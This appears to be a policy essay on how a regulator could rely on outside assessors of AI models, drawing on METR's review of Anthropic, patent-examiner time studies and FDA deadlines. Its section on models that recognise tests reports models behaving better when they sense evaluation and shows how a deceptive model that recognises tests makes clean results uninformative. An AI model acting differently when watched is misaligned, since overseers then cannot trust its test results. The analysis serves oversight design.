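METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, went much deeper. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees. They also saw internal data, including training metrics, computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts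 for a future one, according to a passage from the assessment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without asking to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the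 acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the results may not carry over to messier work.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks. The lack of detail on bottlenecks is a serious gap. METR reported finding no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and readers cannot see how it reached that view.

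Readers can confirm only part of the result. They can look up the scores of released models, but Mowshowitz points out that those scores alone would also be consistent with progress jumping once with Claude Mythos and otherwise keeping its old pace. The scores of unreleased models rule that out, but outsiders can't run those models to check the scores. They also can't check the 80% estimate. They have to trust METR's judgement, and METR had to trust records that Anthropic supplied.

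There is some reason to trust METR, which contradicted Anthropic in public. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But it also said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which the public would not have learned from Anthropic's own report.

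METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. An auditor in Gujarat had a similar reason to be lenient, but risked losing fees rather than access. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. A government examiner with legal powers would not have had to accept that decision.

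A committee of the British House of Commons has since asked to see the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter dated 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, accepting that some material should not be published but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

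### What the regulator has to keep

Any scheme that delegates assessment should include Byrne's distinction between publishing evidence and showing it to officials. A developer can fairly keep trade secrets from its rivals, but a regulator that relies on an assessor needs to see everything the assessor saw, because otherwise it can confirm little except that the assessor signed the report.

The regulator should also assign the assessors and pay them from a fund that developers contribute to. This system is harder to run for AI than for factories, because the threat of expelling an assessor works only if another can take over. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. A regulator with three competent assessors will hesitate to expel one, so it may have to bring in research centres or foreign institutes as replacements.

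The regulator needs a few people of its own who can repeat the tests. If it checked one report in five at random, an assessor that wrote three reports a year would escape any check in about half of all years. Repeating a fifth of the tests in every report would mean that every assessor is checked every year. The regulator should run some of these tests on the version of the model that customers use, without telling the developer when. This is still a lot of work, since METR spent about 28 person-weeks on one question at one company.

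Incident reports should go straight to the regulator as well as to the assessor. Reports of ruptured implants eventually led French inspectors to PIP's factory while its certificate was still valid.

Finally, the regulator has to set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists would leave the final decision with government agencies, but that authority is of little use to officials who cannot tell a good assessment from a bad one. Before the trial, Gujarat's regulator could already punish plants and strike off auditors, but it distrusted the audit reports so much that its reviews of them were mostly a formality.

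## Whether more examiner time reduces errors

Every way of reviewing AI models except pure registration needs someone who can tell a good filing from a bad one, and that person will usually be short of time. Giving reviewers more time might reduce errors, but this is hard to test. Patent offices tend to give more time to harder cases, which also produce more mistakes, so a simple comparison of long and short reviews could make extra time look harmful.

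The American patent office allows a set number of hours for each application and cuts that allowance by 10 to 15% whenever it promotes an examiner. These cuts are close to an unplanned experiment, and Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used them to separate the effect of time from everything else that affects a decision.

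### Following examiners through their promotions

Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million patent applications, filed in or after March 2001 and decided by July 2012, and matched them to staff lists covering about 9,000 examiners. The time an examiner is given depends on the technology and on the examiner's federal pay grade, which ranges from GS-7 for many newcomers to GS-14 for most senior staff. Artificial intelligence was among the most complex fields and compound tools among the simplest.

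| Pay grade | Hours for an artificial intelligence application | Hours for a compound tool application |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 |
| GS-13, able to sign first decisions | 25.3 | 11.0 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 |

Supervisors assign applications within units of eight to fifteen examiners, either at random or according to who has a backlog, without judging the merits first. A promoted examiner should therefore get the same mix of good and bad applications as before. To check this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at the share of applications from large companies, which an examiner cannot influence. This share was flat across the upper grades but rose slightly across the lowest ones, so comparisons with GS-7 are less reliable than the rest.

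They also compared each examiner with the same person's earlier record, which removes the effect of some people being more lenient than others. The effect of experience was harder to separate from that of promotion, because examiners gain years and promotions together. But examiners spend different lengths of time in each grade, which helps separate the two. An examiner's grant rate jumped at each promotion and later drifted down. Among examiners who had spent nine years or more at GS-14, the grant rate was about 7 percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. If experience alone made examiners more lenient, the rate should have kept rising.

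Between GS-7 and GS-14, as the hours roughly halved, an examiner's grant rate rose by 19 percentage points in the simplest estimate and by 9 to 14 points in stricter ones. The average grant rate over the whole period was 68%. Promoted examiners also appeared to search less. The share of earlier documents cited in a patent that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 4 points from an average of 55%. The share of rejections based on obviousness fell by about 4 points. Obviousness rejections take the longest to write because the examiner often has to find several documents that each disclose part of the invention and explain why a skilled person would have combined them.

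The last two promotions also let examiners sign off more of their own work, so weaker supervision could explain some of the rise in grant rates. However, grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, when formal supervision stayed the same. Supervisors may still have informally relaxed their checks. Frakes and Wasserman reply that careless examiners would have made fewer rejections of every kind, but rejections for unpatentable subject matter, which need no search, did not fall.

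By one estimate, the U.S. patent office would grant 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year, or nearly a fifth fewer, if every examiner had as many hours per application as a junior examiner at grade GS-7.

### Whether the extra grants are mistakes

A higher grant rate is evidence of more errors only if examiners with enough time usually reach the right answer, which Frakes and Wasserman assume. In support, they point out that owners placed less value on the patents examiners issued after promotion. Patents issued at GS-14 were 21 percentage points less likely to be renewed after four years than those issued at GS-7, and 42 percentage points less likely after eight. But owners renew patents that are worth money to them, so they may drop a patent on a new, non-obvious invention that has no commercial use, or keep an invalid patent because they can use it to demand licence fees.

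Some of the extra refusals at GS-7 may also have been wrong. A new examiner with 45 hours might build a plausible but mistaken case against a good application, and an inventor without money for lawyers might give up. In the data, that application looks the same as one correctly refused. IPWatchdog made a related complaint about the pair's later work on the cost of doubling examination time, calling it "infected with the 'bad patents' premise".

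Counting grants could also understate the harm from rushed examination. The economists Feng and Jaravel suggest that examiners affect patents mainly through how they craft the ones they grant. A hurried examiner might grant a claim covering a whole class of machines, while a careful one would have narrowed it to a single design, yet both would count as one grant. A regulator reviewing an AI model could make the same kind of mistake by clearing it for everyone when it was safe only for vetted users.

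### Drug patents and a second opinion from Europe

In their study of drug patents, Frakes and Wasserman used a better test of validity. Many companies apply for the same patent in both America and Europe, and the study counted the American patent as probably valid if the European patent office allowed the application. The European office applies similar rules but spends more on each application and has examiners work in teams.

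One study examined 2,678 secondary patents, on features such as dosage, and 624 patents on active ingredients. The European Patent Office allowed 84% of the secondary patents and 92% of the active-ingredient patents. For secondary patents, the European success rate was about 10 points lower when the American examiner was a GS-14, who had less than 18 hours for the review, than when the examiner was a GS-11, who had nearly 25. From this difference, the study calculated that 50% more time would reduce the share of invalid secondary patents by 10 points. Since 16% of secondary patents fail the European test on average, the extra time would eliminate more than half of the invalid ones.

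The direction of this effect is better established than its size. In the months after a promotion, the European success rate of an examiner's secondary patents dropped by more than 10 points, but it recovered within about a year. Frakes and Wasserman think that examiners improve with experience and that each promotion interrupts the improvement. They acknowledge that examiners might also slack off for a while after a promotion. Or examiners might need a few months to learn a faster routine. If either of these last two explanations is right, a permanent increase in hours would achieve less than the calculation suggests.

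A separate test does not rely on promotions. In February 2010 the office gave all examiners two more hours per application. Secondary patents were 9.1 percentage points more likely to succeed in Europe in the two years after the change than in the two years before. Because every examiner got the extra hours, there was no comparison group, and something else may have changed at the same time. The result is also suspiciously large, because two extra hours seem to have had almost as much effect as the seven-hour difference between a GS-11 and a GS-14.

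Frakes and Wasserman found no effect of examiner time for active-ingredient patents, but the sample was small, and the difference in effect between the two kinds of patent was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). There is still good reason to expect a difference, because an examiner can search directly for an active ingredient's chemical structure, and patent law has fairly clear rules on when a close relative of a known compound is obvious. To judge a slow-release version of a known drug, the examiner has to look for anything that might have suggested slow release to a chemist, then decide whether the step was inventive.

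Time therefore seems to matter most where the standard is hard to apply. In AI review, checking that a developer ran every test on a published list is more like examining a patent application for an active ingredient. Judging whether a model gives novices too much help is more like examining one for a slow-release pill, and extra days are better spent on that judgment. A regulator can also save reviewers time by writing a clearer standard.

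### Examiners who recognise a weak application

Other researchers doubt that lack of time is the main problem. In *Why Weak Patents?*, Lei and Wright (2009) studied American patents filed between 1990 and 1995 that also had European applications. They used software to compare the texts and find earlier patents that resembled each invention but that nobody had cited. They took a higher share of these missed patents to mean that the examiner had put less effort into the search.

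Lei and Wright found that the American patents with more missed documents did better in Europe, even among those that the same examiner had handled in the same field and year. If examiners could not tell good applications from bad ones, they would search equally hard on both, and the patents with the most missed documents should be the weakest. Lei and Wright concluded that examiners search lightly when an application looks strong and harder when it looks weak, because they need a document to justify a refusal. If the applicant persists, the examiner eventually gives in. Almost 35% of the American patents in the sample failed in Europe. The published version of the paper, *Why weak patents?* (2017), concluded that examiners can identify "a substantial portion of the weak patents that they issue".

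Lei and Wright inferred that the office could stop many weak patents without hiring anyone, by making it easier for examiners to refuse them. But they did not measure what examiners would do with more hours, so their evidence does not contradict Frakes and Wasserman's. When examiners bear the burden of proof, they need time to establish the grounds for refusing a patent they suspect is weak.

An invented example shows how the two remedies compare. Of 100 applications, 30 are bad. After 20 hours on each, an examiner suspects 24 of the bad ones and, wrongly, 7 of the good ones, but has found disqualifying documents for only 15 of the bad ones. The examiner refuses those 15 and grants the rest, including the other 15 bad applications. With more time, the examiner might find documents for another five, leaving 10 bad patents. If applicants instead had to overcome the examiner's suspicion, and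 none of them managed it, only 6 bad applications would be granted, but 7 good ones would be refused.

Moving the burden of proof therefore prevents more false approvals than giving examiners more time does, but it also causes some false refusals. Whether those refusals are acceptable depends on the product. Wrongly refusing a patent on a garden tool may not be acceptable, but delaying a few harmless releases by a month may be when the models under review could help someone build a weapon.

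### The patent office's case against more time

The patent office also disputes the need for more time. Its officials told GAO for a 2025 audit that extra examination time brings diminishing returns and that applicants are satisfied with the present balance of speed and quality. Applicants' satisfaction is weak evidence, because most of the harm from a bad patent falls on other people. Diminishing returns are likely, but an extra hour of examination can still be worth paying for even if it helps less than the previous hour.

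The office's own figures do not fit its argument well. After a review in 2019, it raised the average time allowance by about 9%. In the 2020 financial year, its quality team found at least one fault in 2,708 of the 12,012 decisions it sampled, or 22.5%. By 2023 the figure was 1,984 of 12,027, or 16.5%. In its reply to the audit, the office said the new allowance had supported this improvement.

GAO objected that the office had never rigorously evaluated the effect of giving examiners more time. In the same years, the office changed how it appraised examiners, added AI search tools and introduced new training, and any of these could have reduced the faults. The decline in faults is consistent with more time helping, but it is much weaker evidence than Frakes and Wasserman's comparison of the same examiners at different grades.

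The office also argued that examiners have enough time, since more than 45% of them beat their production goals by over 3% in 2023. But in all six of GAO's focus groups, which included nearly 50 examiners, participants described working unpaid or during paid leave to reach those goals. In most groups, examiners said they often did not finish a thorough search. "Asking for additional time in my art unit is a cardinal sin," one told the auditors. Examiners have an interest in lighter quotas, and GAO did not measure how common the unpaid work was. Still, an office can't tell from output alone whether its staff are keeping to the official hours. An AI regulator that wants to know how long a good review takes will have to record the hours its testers actually work.

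### How an office counts its own mistakes

The figure of 16.5% comes from the office's best measure of quality. Each year a separate team checks about 12,000 randomly chosen decisions, roughly 1% of the total, against four legal requirements. In 2023, between 92% and 98% of decisions complied with each requirement, but only 84% complied with all four. If the four kinds of mistake were independent, about 82% would comply with all four, so the combined rate is lower mostly because each decision has four chances to fail. Similarly, a regulator that ran four tests on an AI model, each 95% reliable and with independent errors, would get all four right only about 81% of the time.

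The office publishes the combined figure in a spreadsheet but has set no target for it. It argues that separate rates better show where examiners go wrong. That is true for managers planning training, but an outsider who saw only the separate rates could easily miss that about one decision in six had a fault.

The 84% is a share of examiners' decisions, including rejections as well as grants, although GAO's summary calls it a share of patents. The team marks a decision as faulty if the examiner wrongly rejected or wrongly allowed even one claim out of twenty, so the figure doesn't mean that one patent in six is invalid. An AI regulator should report false approvals and false refusals separately, because a single error rate could improve while reviewers approved a larger number of dangerous models.

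GAO also found that the office's rechecks were biased towards passes. Between the 2021 financial year and May 2024, managers changed the outcome of 41 completed reviews for reasons other than technical errors, and 39 of those changes turned a fault into a pass. The records for 30 of the 41 gave no reason. There were more than 40,000 reviews in that period, so these changes could hardly have affected the overall rate. Managers also seldom rechecked decisions that had passed, which is a more serious weakness because faults the team had missed stayed in the statistics as correct decisions. The office told GAO it was already testing a procedure that would check passes and faults equally.

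Supervisors' reviews of individual examiners were even less reliable. A supervisor must check at least eight decisions a year per examiner but need not choose them at random, and one examiner said the supervisor let staff pick their own. Supervisors can also leave errors out of the rating and handle them through coaching. The office then divides the remaining errors by all the decisions the examiner issued, including those nobody checked. An examiner who issued the usual 140 decisions and made a clear error in all eight that the supervisor reviewed would have an error rate of 5.7%, under the 6.49% limit for a passing grade.

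In 2023 about 84% of examiners received one of the top two ratings for quality. The office replied that since the 2021 financial year it had taken action against more than 500 examiners over poor-quality work, and that more than 400 of them had left. The ratings evidently identify some bad work, but a researcher could not use them to test whether extra time helps.

Court rulings look like a more independent measure, but few patents ever reach one. Courts find about 40% of litigated patents invalid, according to research cited by GAO. Companies often pay for a licence when a patent is strong and go to court when it is weak, so this figure makes patents in general look worse than they are. Litigants also search much harder than an examiner could. The office studied its appeal board's 2021 decisions on challenged patents and found that 93% of the grounds relied on at least one document the examiner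 had not considered. The law may also change between the grant and the ruling. But owners of bad patents can settle cheaply to avoid a ruling, so the courts miss some of the worst cases.

Comparing patent offices avoids relying on litigation, but offices set different standards. *Low-Quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder* judges each office studied by its own standard and estimates that each mistakenly granted fewer than 10% of its patents. Japan had a higher share of mistakes than the United States, largely because its standard was higher. An office can therefore reduce its measured error rate by lowering its standard.

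| Measure | Result | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks by the US office (GAO) | 16% of decisions had a fault in 2023 | Wrong refusals count as well as wrong grants |
| European result for the same invention (Lei and Wright) | Almost 35% of sampled US patents failed | Some applicants may have withdrawn for business reasons |
| Court rulings (GAO) | About 40% of litigated patents were invalid | Few patents reach a ruling, and they are unusual |
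| Each office's own standard (*Low-Quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder*) | Under 10% of grants were mistakes | A low standard gives a low error rate |

Estimates of the error rate range from under 10% to about 40%, even though patent law has a written standard and officials can reopen a file years later. A body that reviews AI models under a vague or secret standard would find its errors harder to measure, because two of its own officials could disagree about whether clearing the same model had been a mistake.

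### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Patent examiners have a budget of hours, but an AI reviewer is more likely to have a deadline. The closest evidence on deadlines comes from medicines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies began paying fees for reviews, and in return the FDA agreed to act on most applications within a fixed time. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues found that approvals then clustered just before the deadlines, and that the drugs approved at that point had more safety problems once on sale. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a survey of the research, treats this as a sign that deadlines may affect the quality of decisions as well as their timing.

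FDA staff disputed the safety finding, saying that Carpenter's team had some of the approval data wrong and that the agency's own records showed no reliable link. The team corrected its data and still reported a link. Regulators withdraw few drugs for safety reasons, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change the result.

The drugs approved just before the deadline may also have been more likely to cause problems however long the review took, because a reviewer with doubts about a drug asks more questions, which pushes the decision towards the deadline. Comparing them with drugs approved just after a missed deadline would help to settle this. The late drugs should have at least as many problems if difficult drugs explain the pattern, and fewer if the rush explains it.

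Studies of total drug review time have not settled the matter either. The economist Mary Olson linked faster reviews to more reports of serious side effects, while Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang found no such link. The evidence for the bunching is firmer and shows that officials adjust their decisions to the calendar, but harm to patients remains plausible and uncertain.

The FDA's deadlines are also milder than those in some AI proposals. If the agency misses one, the drug stays off the market, whereas OpenAI's plan would let the developer go ahead.

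### What carries over to AI review

AI regulators could bear the burden of proof, as patent examiners do and as regulators would under the draft bill that Anthropic showed to Congress. A reviewer who ran out of time would then have to clear the model, and Frakes and Wasserman's results suggest that shorter reviews would lead to more false approvals. If the developer had to prove safety instead, a shortage of time would cause delays and false refusals.

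Deadline pressures also apply to AI testing. Executive Order 14409 already limits the government's early access to 30 days, and how much testing gets done in that time depends on how many testers are free. If three companies submitted models in the same week, each might get a third of the attention, even though the official review period hadn't changed. Because the order gives officials no power to refuse a release, a rushed test would lead to a missed warning rather than a wrongful approval.

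The patent office handles far more cases than an AI regulator would. It received about 527,000 applications in the 2024 financial year and employed nearly 9,000 examiners, so even one extra hour per application is expensive. A body that reviews 20 frontier models a year could give each of them hundreds of extra hours for less money, but it would have too few cases to learn from its own record as the patent office can. Suppose that longer reviews cut false approvals from 16% to 6%, about the size of the effect in the drug-patent study. To have a good chance of detecting that improvement, the body would need roughly 150 short reviews and 150 long ones, which would take 15 years. And if its true rate of false approvals were 10%, it would still have none in about one year out of eight.

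An AI reviewer also has no equivalent of prior art. A patent examiner can search more than 12 million American patents, and anyone can check the document the search finds. Published attacks on earlier models give a tester some ideas, but the danger in a new model may not be written down anywhere, so the tester has to find it by experiment.

Extra time therefore works differently. As a rough model, suppose each day of testing has the same chance *h* of exposing a danger. After *t* days, the chance that the testers have found it is

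1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*.

If *h*, the daily chance of finding the danger, is 30%, ten days of testing give a 97% chance of finding it, and another ten days add less than 3 points. If *h* is 1%, ten days give about a 10% chance and twenty give about 18%, so doubling the time nearly doubles the chance. The patent officials' argument about diminishing returns would therefore hold for obvious dangers but not for well-hidden ones. Real testers try their best ideas first, so their returns would fall faster than these figures suggest. If the developer has given them a restricted version that cannot show the danger, *h* is zero and more time will not help.

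Nobody knows *h* for the dangers that matter most, but a review body could estimate it by testing models with planted faults. It could ask another institute to prepare a set of small models, some with known hidden faults and some harmless, and give teams of testers different amounts of time to examine them without telling them which were which. Planted faults might be easier to find than natural ones, so the results would probably be too optimistic. The body would still learn how much an extra week helped and how often its testers flagged a harmless model.

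## How applicants exploit a reviewer's limits

Unlike a planted fault, an applicant can adapt to the reviewer. Patent lawyers know that American examiners earn most of their credit for the first decision on an application, so an applicant who saves the difficult material until after that decision leaves the examiner few hours to review it.

### Broad claims, late rewrites and long lists

In the 2025 GAO audit and the patent office's own staff surveys, examiners described some applicants who begin with claims "so broad they obscure the purported invention", then amend them heavily after the first rejection. By then the examiner has spent much of the available time searching for something the applicant may never have expected to own. One examiner complained that applicants who "rewrite the entire claim set" leave about four hours to examine what is really a new application. Survey respondents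 believed that these applicants wanted to force the office to grant a patent.

Patent office officials agree that this happens, but they say companies often file before they know whether an invention will sell, so they spend little on the first draft. Once the product looks promising, they pay lawyers to write better claims. The file would look the same whether the applicant was saving money or exploiting the examiner's limited time, and GAO's only evidence about motive is what examiners believe. Researchers could test the two explanations by checking whether applicants rewrite more when their examiner has fewer hours, since the commercial motive wouldn't depend on the examiner's hours. But a rewritten application takes the examiner more time whatever the motive.

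Examiners also complained to GAO that some applicants submit disclosure lists citing far more earlier patents than anyone could read in the time allowed. Officials suggested that these applicants fear being accused of hiding something. In 2024 the office had one group of examiners decide on applications before reading the lists, and about 93% of them left their first decision unchanged afterwards. The lists may therefore contain little that matters, but an examiner who skimmed 200 documents in an hour would also have found little to change.

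The incentives behind these tactics remain. According to USPTO (the patent office), examiners still earn the most credit for the first decision under the fiscal 2026 appraisal rules. In a client note for the law firm Buchalter, Datta and Shinbashi (2026) report that examiners must now meet 100% of their production goal, up from 95%, and need approval for a second interview with an applicant.

### Applications that outlast a refusal

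An applicant whose claims have been rejected can pay to reopen the file with a "request for continued examination". The applicant can also file a continuation, a new application based on the same description of the invention, while the earlier application is still pending. The office sets no limit on either. The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017), which presents proposals by Frakes and Wasserman, concludes that the office "can never definitively reject an application". When the backlog grew, the office became more likely to grant patents in fields where applicants often refile, apparently because a grant was the surest way to close the file.

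Continuations tripled from about 40,000 in the 2010 financial year to 122,800 in 2022, according to USPTO's *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024). But about 80% of them follow an application that has already become a patent, so most of these applicants are building on a patent they already have rather than wearing down an examiner who rejected them.

Critics accuse companies, especially in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, of surrounding one product with many similar patents that competitors must avoid or fight. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *The United States Patent and Trademark Office Needs to Strengthen Its Patent* (2025) examined the office's quality checks on continuing applications, which include continuations. About 17% of the decisions checked in fiscal 2021 to 2023 contained an error under the main legal requirements, close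 to the 16.5% for all applications in 2023. The rate rose to about 25% when the auditors included double patenting errors, which mostly concern a second patent on an obvious variation of the first.

The office also checks some approvals of applications with many continuations, and found faults in almost 39% of the approvals it checked. It does not choose them at random, so the figure applies to a difficult group. The auditors did not examine applicants' motives. But a manager told them that examiners can easily miss double patenting in a large family of applications, and an examiner gets no more time for such an application than for a new one.

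### Matcham and Schankerman's model of the negotiation

Matcham and Schankerman (2023), in *Screening Property Rights for Innovation*, estimated how much applicants overclaim and what might stop them. They model examination, which they found relatively effective in America, as mentioned earlier, as a negotiation. The applicant decides how much to exaggerate, and the examiner searches the prior art and grants or rejects the application. A rejected applicant either gives up or narrows the claims and pays for another round.

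Matcham and Schankerman call the exaggeration padding. Suppose the honest version of a claim is worth *v* and lies at a distance *D* from the nearest earlier claim. Padding it by a factor *p* gives

value = *p* × *v* and distance = *D* / *p*.

An honest applicant does not pad the claim (*p* = 1). The examiner should refuse any claim whose distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below a threshold of about 0.5. If the honest claim has a distance of 0.60, padding it by 15% makes it worth 15% more and lowers its distance to 0.52, which is still above the threshold. Padding it by 30% would lower the distance to 0.46, and the examiner should refuse it.

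To measure each claim's distance from the prior art, software converted its text into numbers representing its meaning and compared them with those for every claim the office had granted before. The researchers then found the smallest distance at which each examiner had ever granted a claim, and used the strictest examiner's as the threshold. Because nobody can observe the honest version of a claim, they estimated padding by finding the values that made their model reproduce real rates of grant, abandonment and renewal. Padding averaged 8%, and a tenth of applications had 31% or more.

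*How well does patent screening work?* (Phillips and Schankerman, 2026), a podcast about the latest version of the research, reports that 81% of claims start below the threshold. Padding cannot explain most of these, because the average unpadded claim in the 2023 draft lies at only 0.37 and would fail anyway. Negotiation removes most of the claims below the threshold. Only 7% of granted claims are still below it, although 19% of granted patents contain at least one.

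The researchers then changed the rules in the model, with these results:

| Simulated rule | Average padding | Grants with a bad claim | Abandoned applications with a good claim | Inventors who do not apply | Yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | 8.0% | 18.8% | 36.5% | 6.3% | $25.5 billion |
| $50,000 fee per extra round | 5.9% | 17.7% | 39.8% | 12.2% | $27.5 billion |
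| Two rounds at most | 0.8% | 11.9% | 56.1% | 51.1% | $23.1 billion |
| One round only | −2.3% | 0.5% | 91.7% | 79.6% | $14.1 billion |
| No credit after the first round | 7.9% | 18.7% | 36.3% | 6.3% | $25.5 billion |
| Examiners' concern for accuracy cut by 85% | 8.0% | 89.3% | 22.4% | 3.9% | $43.0 billion |

Limiting the rounds of negotiation works best against padding. With only one round, applicants claim slightly less than they deserve, because a rejected claim gets no second chance. The cost to society falls by 45%, but largely because four inventors in five no longer apply, which saves a lot of lawyers' and examiners' time. In a summary for the University of Akron, Matcham concedes that a limit would also drive out applicants who needed to make only moderate changes. Fees are a weaker tool, because the office would have to charge about $600,000 per round to shorten negotiations as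 much as a two-round limit does.

In the model, removing all credit after the first round changes almost nothing, because most examiners dislike granting bad claims enough to keep refusing them. This seems to contradict what examiners told GAO, but an applicant in the model cannot use the tactic they described, which is to rewrite everything and leave the examiner four hours for a new search. The model instead assumes that a rejected applicant narrows each rejected claim by a quarter, and that the examiner judges the later versions as accurately as the first. It also considers one application at a time, without the quota that makes an examiner hurry on to the next. The simulation is therefore poor evidence about that tactic, but better evidence that an agency should hire people who care about getting the answer right.

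### Counterparts in AI

AI developers have already reported results selectively, at least on public leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The site, where users vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, let developers test privately and publish only the scores they chose. If the scores of 27 equally good versions differ only by luck, the highest will be about two standard deviations above the true level on average. A developer could mislead a safety reviewer in the same way by running several tests for a dangerous ability and reporting only the most reassuring result, even if every number in the filing were accurate.

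Meta also provides the clearest case of testing one version and releasing another. The Llama 4 Maverick model that ranked second on the leaderboard was an experimental version tuned for conversation, as Meta mentioned in its announcement. The version that people could download ranked 32nd once the site added it. Such a mismatch can be innocent, because testing takes weeks and developers keep improving the model in the meantime. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI often ran safety tests on earlier versions of its models. OpenAI replied that these were essentially the same as the released ones, but outsiders could not confirm this.

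Tuning to known tests is harder to prove, because public test questions spread across the internet and get into training data by accident. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although the leading models showed little sign of a drop. The models whose scores fell had probably learned some of the public test, but the drop does not show that anyone intended this.

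Developers also leave testing late. According to the same Financial Times report, some testers had less than a week to check a new OpenAI model, compared with months for GPT-4. Competition alone could explain the hurry. But if the law let developers release a model whenever the reviewer missed a deadline, a developer in a hurry would benefit from submitting when the reviewer was busy, even if it wasn't trying to avoid scrutiny.

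None of these cases shows a developer deceiving a government reviewer. The other patent tactics are only possibilities in AI. A developer could bury an important result in a very long filing, but a company that wanted to be open might write just as much. A developer could also ask for clearance for every use and narrow the request only when challenged, or submit slightly altered versions of a failed model until one passed. If each review had a 20% chance of missing the problem, and the reviews were independent, the chance that at least one version would pass would be 49% in three attempts and 67% in five.

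### Models that recognise a test

Unlike patent examiners, AI testers also face the risk that a product may behave differently because it recognises the test. Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected official emissions tests and reduced a diesel car's pollution only while the test lasted, a practice regulators exposed in 2015. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to.

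Developers have themselves reported evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test. In September 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its published account of the model's testing, reported that the model had remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. A study published the same month by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found evidence that recognising a test made models less likely to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule.

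A model can recognize tests so often that a tester declines to give a verdict. Apollo had early access to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw no serious misconduct in preliminary testing but decided against a formal assessment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

A clean test result is weaker evidence if a deceptive model can recognise the test. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden tendency to deceive users, and a test exposes that tendency 80% of the time if the model behaves as usual. Harmless models always pass. A clean result then reduces the chance of a hidden tendency from 10% to about 2%. If a deceptive model recognises the test half the time, and behaves well whenever it does, the chance after a clean result is about 6%. If it always recognises the test, the chance stays at 10%,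 so the reviewer learns nothing from the result.

A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens a bad result less than a clean one. A model that writes a working cyberattack has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. A clean result on a test of ability also remains valid, unless the model deliberately held back. Awareness most weakens tests of how a model chooses to behave. A reviewer should therefore report how often the model appeared to recognise the test, and should not assume that a model that never mentioned the test failed to notice it.

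### What the remedies cost a small agency

| Remedy | Tactic it answers | Main cost to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of candour, with penalties | Reporting only the reassuring results | Lawyers and investigators when it suspects a breach |
| Held-out tests | Tuning to known tests | Experts to write new questions and replace those that leak |
| Random audits | Selective or careless reports | Staff who can repeat a developer's tests, even in busy weeks |
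| Fees that rise with repeat filings | Resubmitting until a version passes | Very little, apart from deciding what counts as a repeat |
| Comparing the tested and released models | Releasing a different version | Computing time and repeated checks after release |

The duty of candour in American patent law shows how a harsh penalty can backfire. Applicants must disclose what they know to be material, and a court can make the whole patent unenforceable if they deliberately hide it. In *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), the federal appeals court for patents made this penalty harder to obtain, partly because frightened applicants were flooding examiners with marginal documents. An AI regulator could avoid some of this by asking for a complete log of the tests the developer ran, including those it abandoned, and a short signed statement of the most worrying results. The reviewer could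 start with the statement, and an investigator could consult the log if needed. Even so, an agency would seldom discover a test missing from the log without help from someone inside the company.

The patent office now charges $200 for disclosure lists of more than 50 references, $500 for more than 100 and $800 for more than 200, according to the law firm Brooks Kushman (2024). Fees this small would not deter a company about to launch a frontier model, so a page limit on the signed statement would be more effective.

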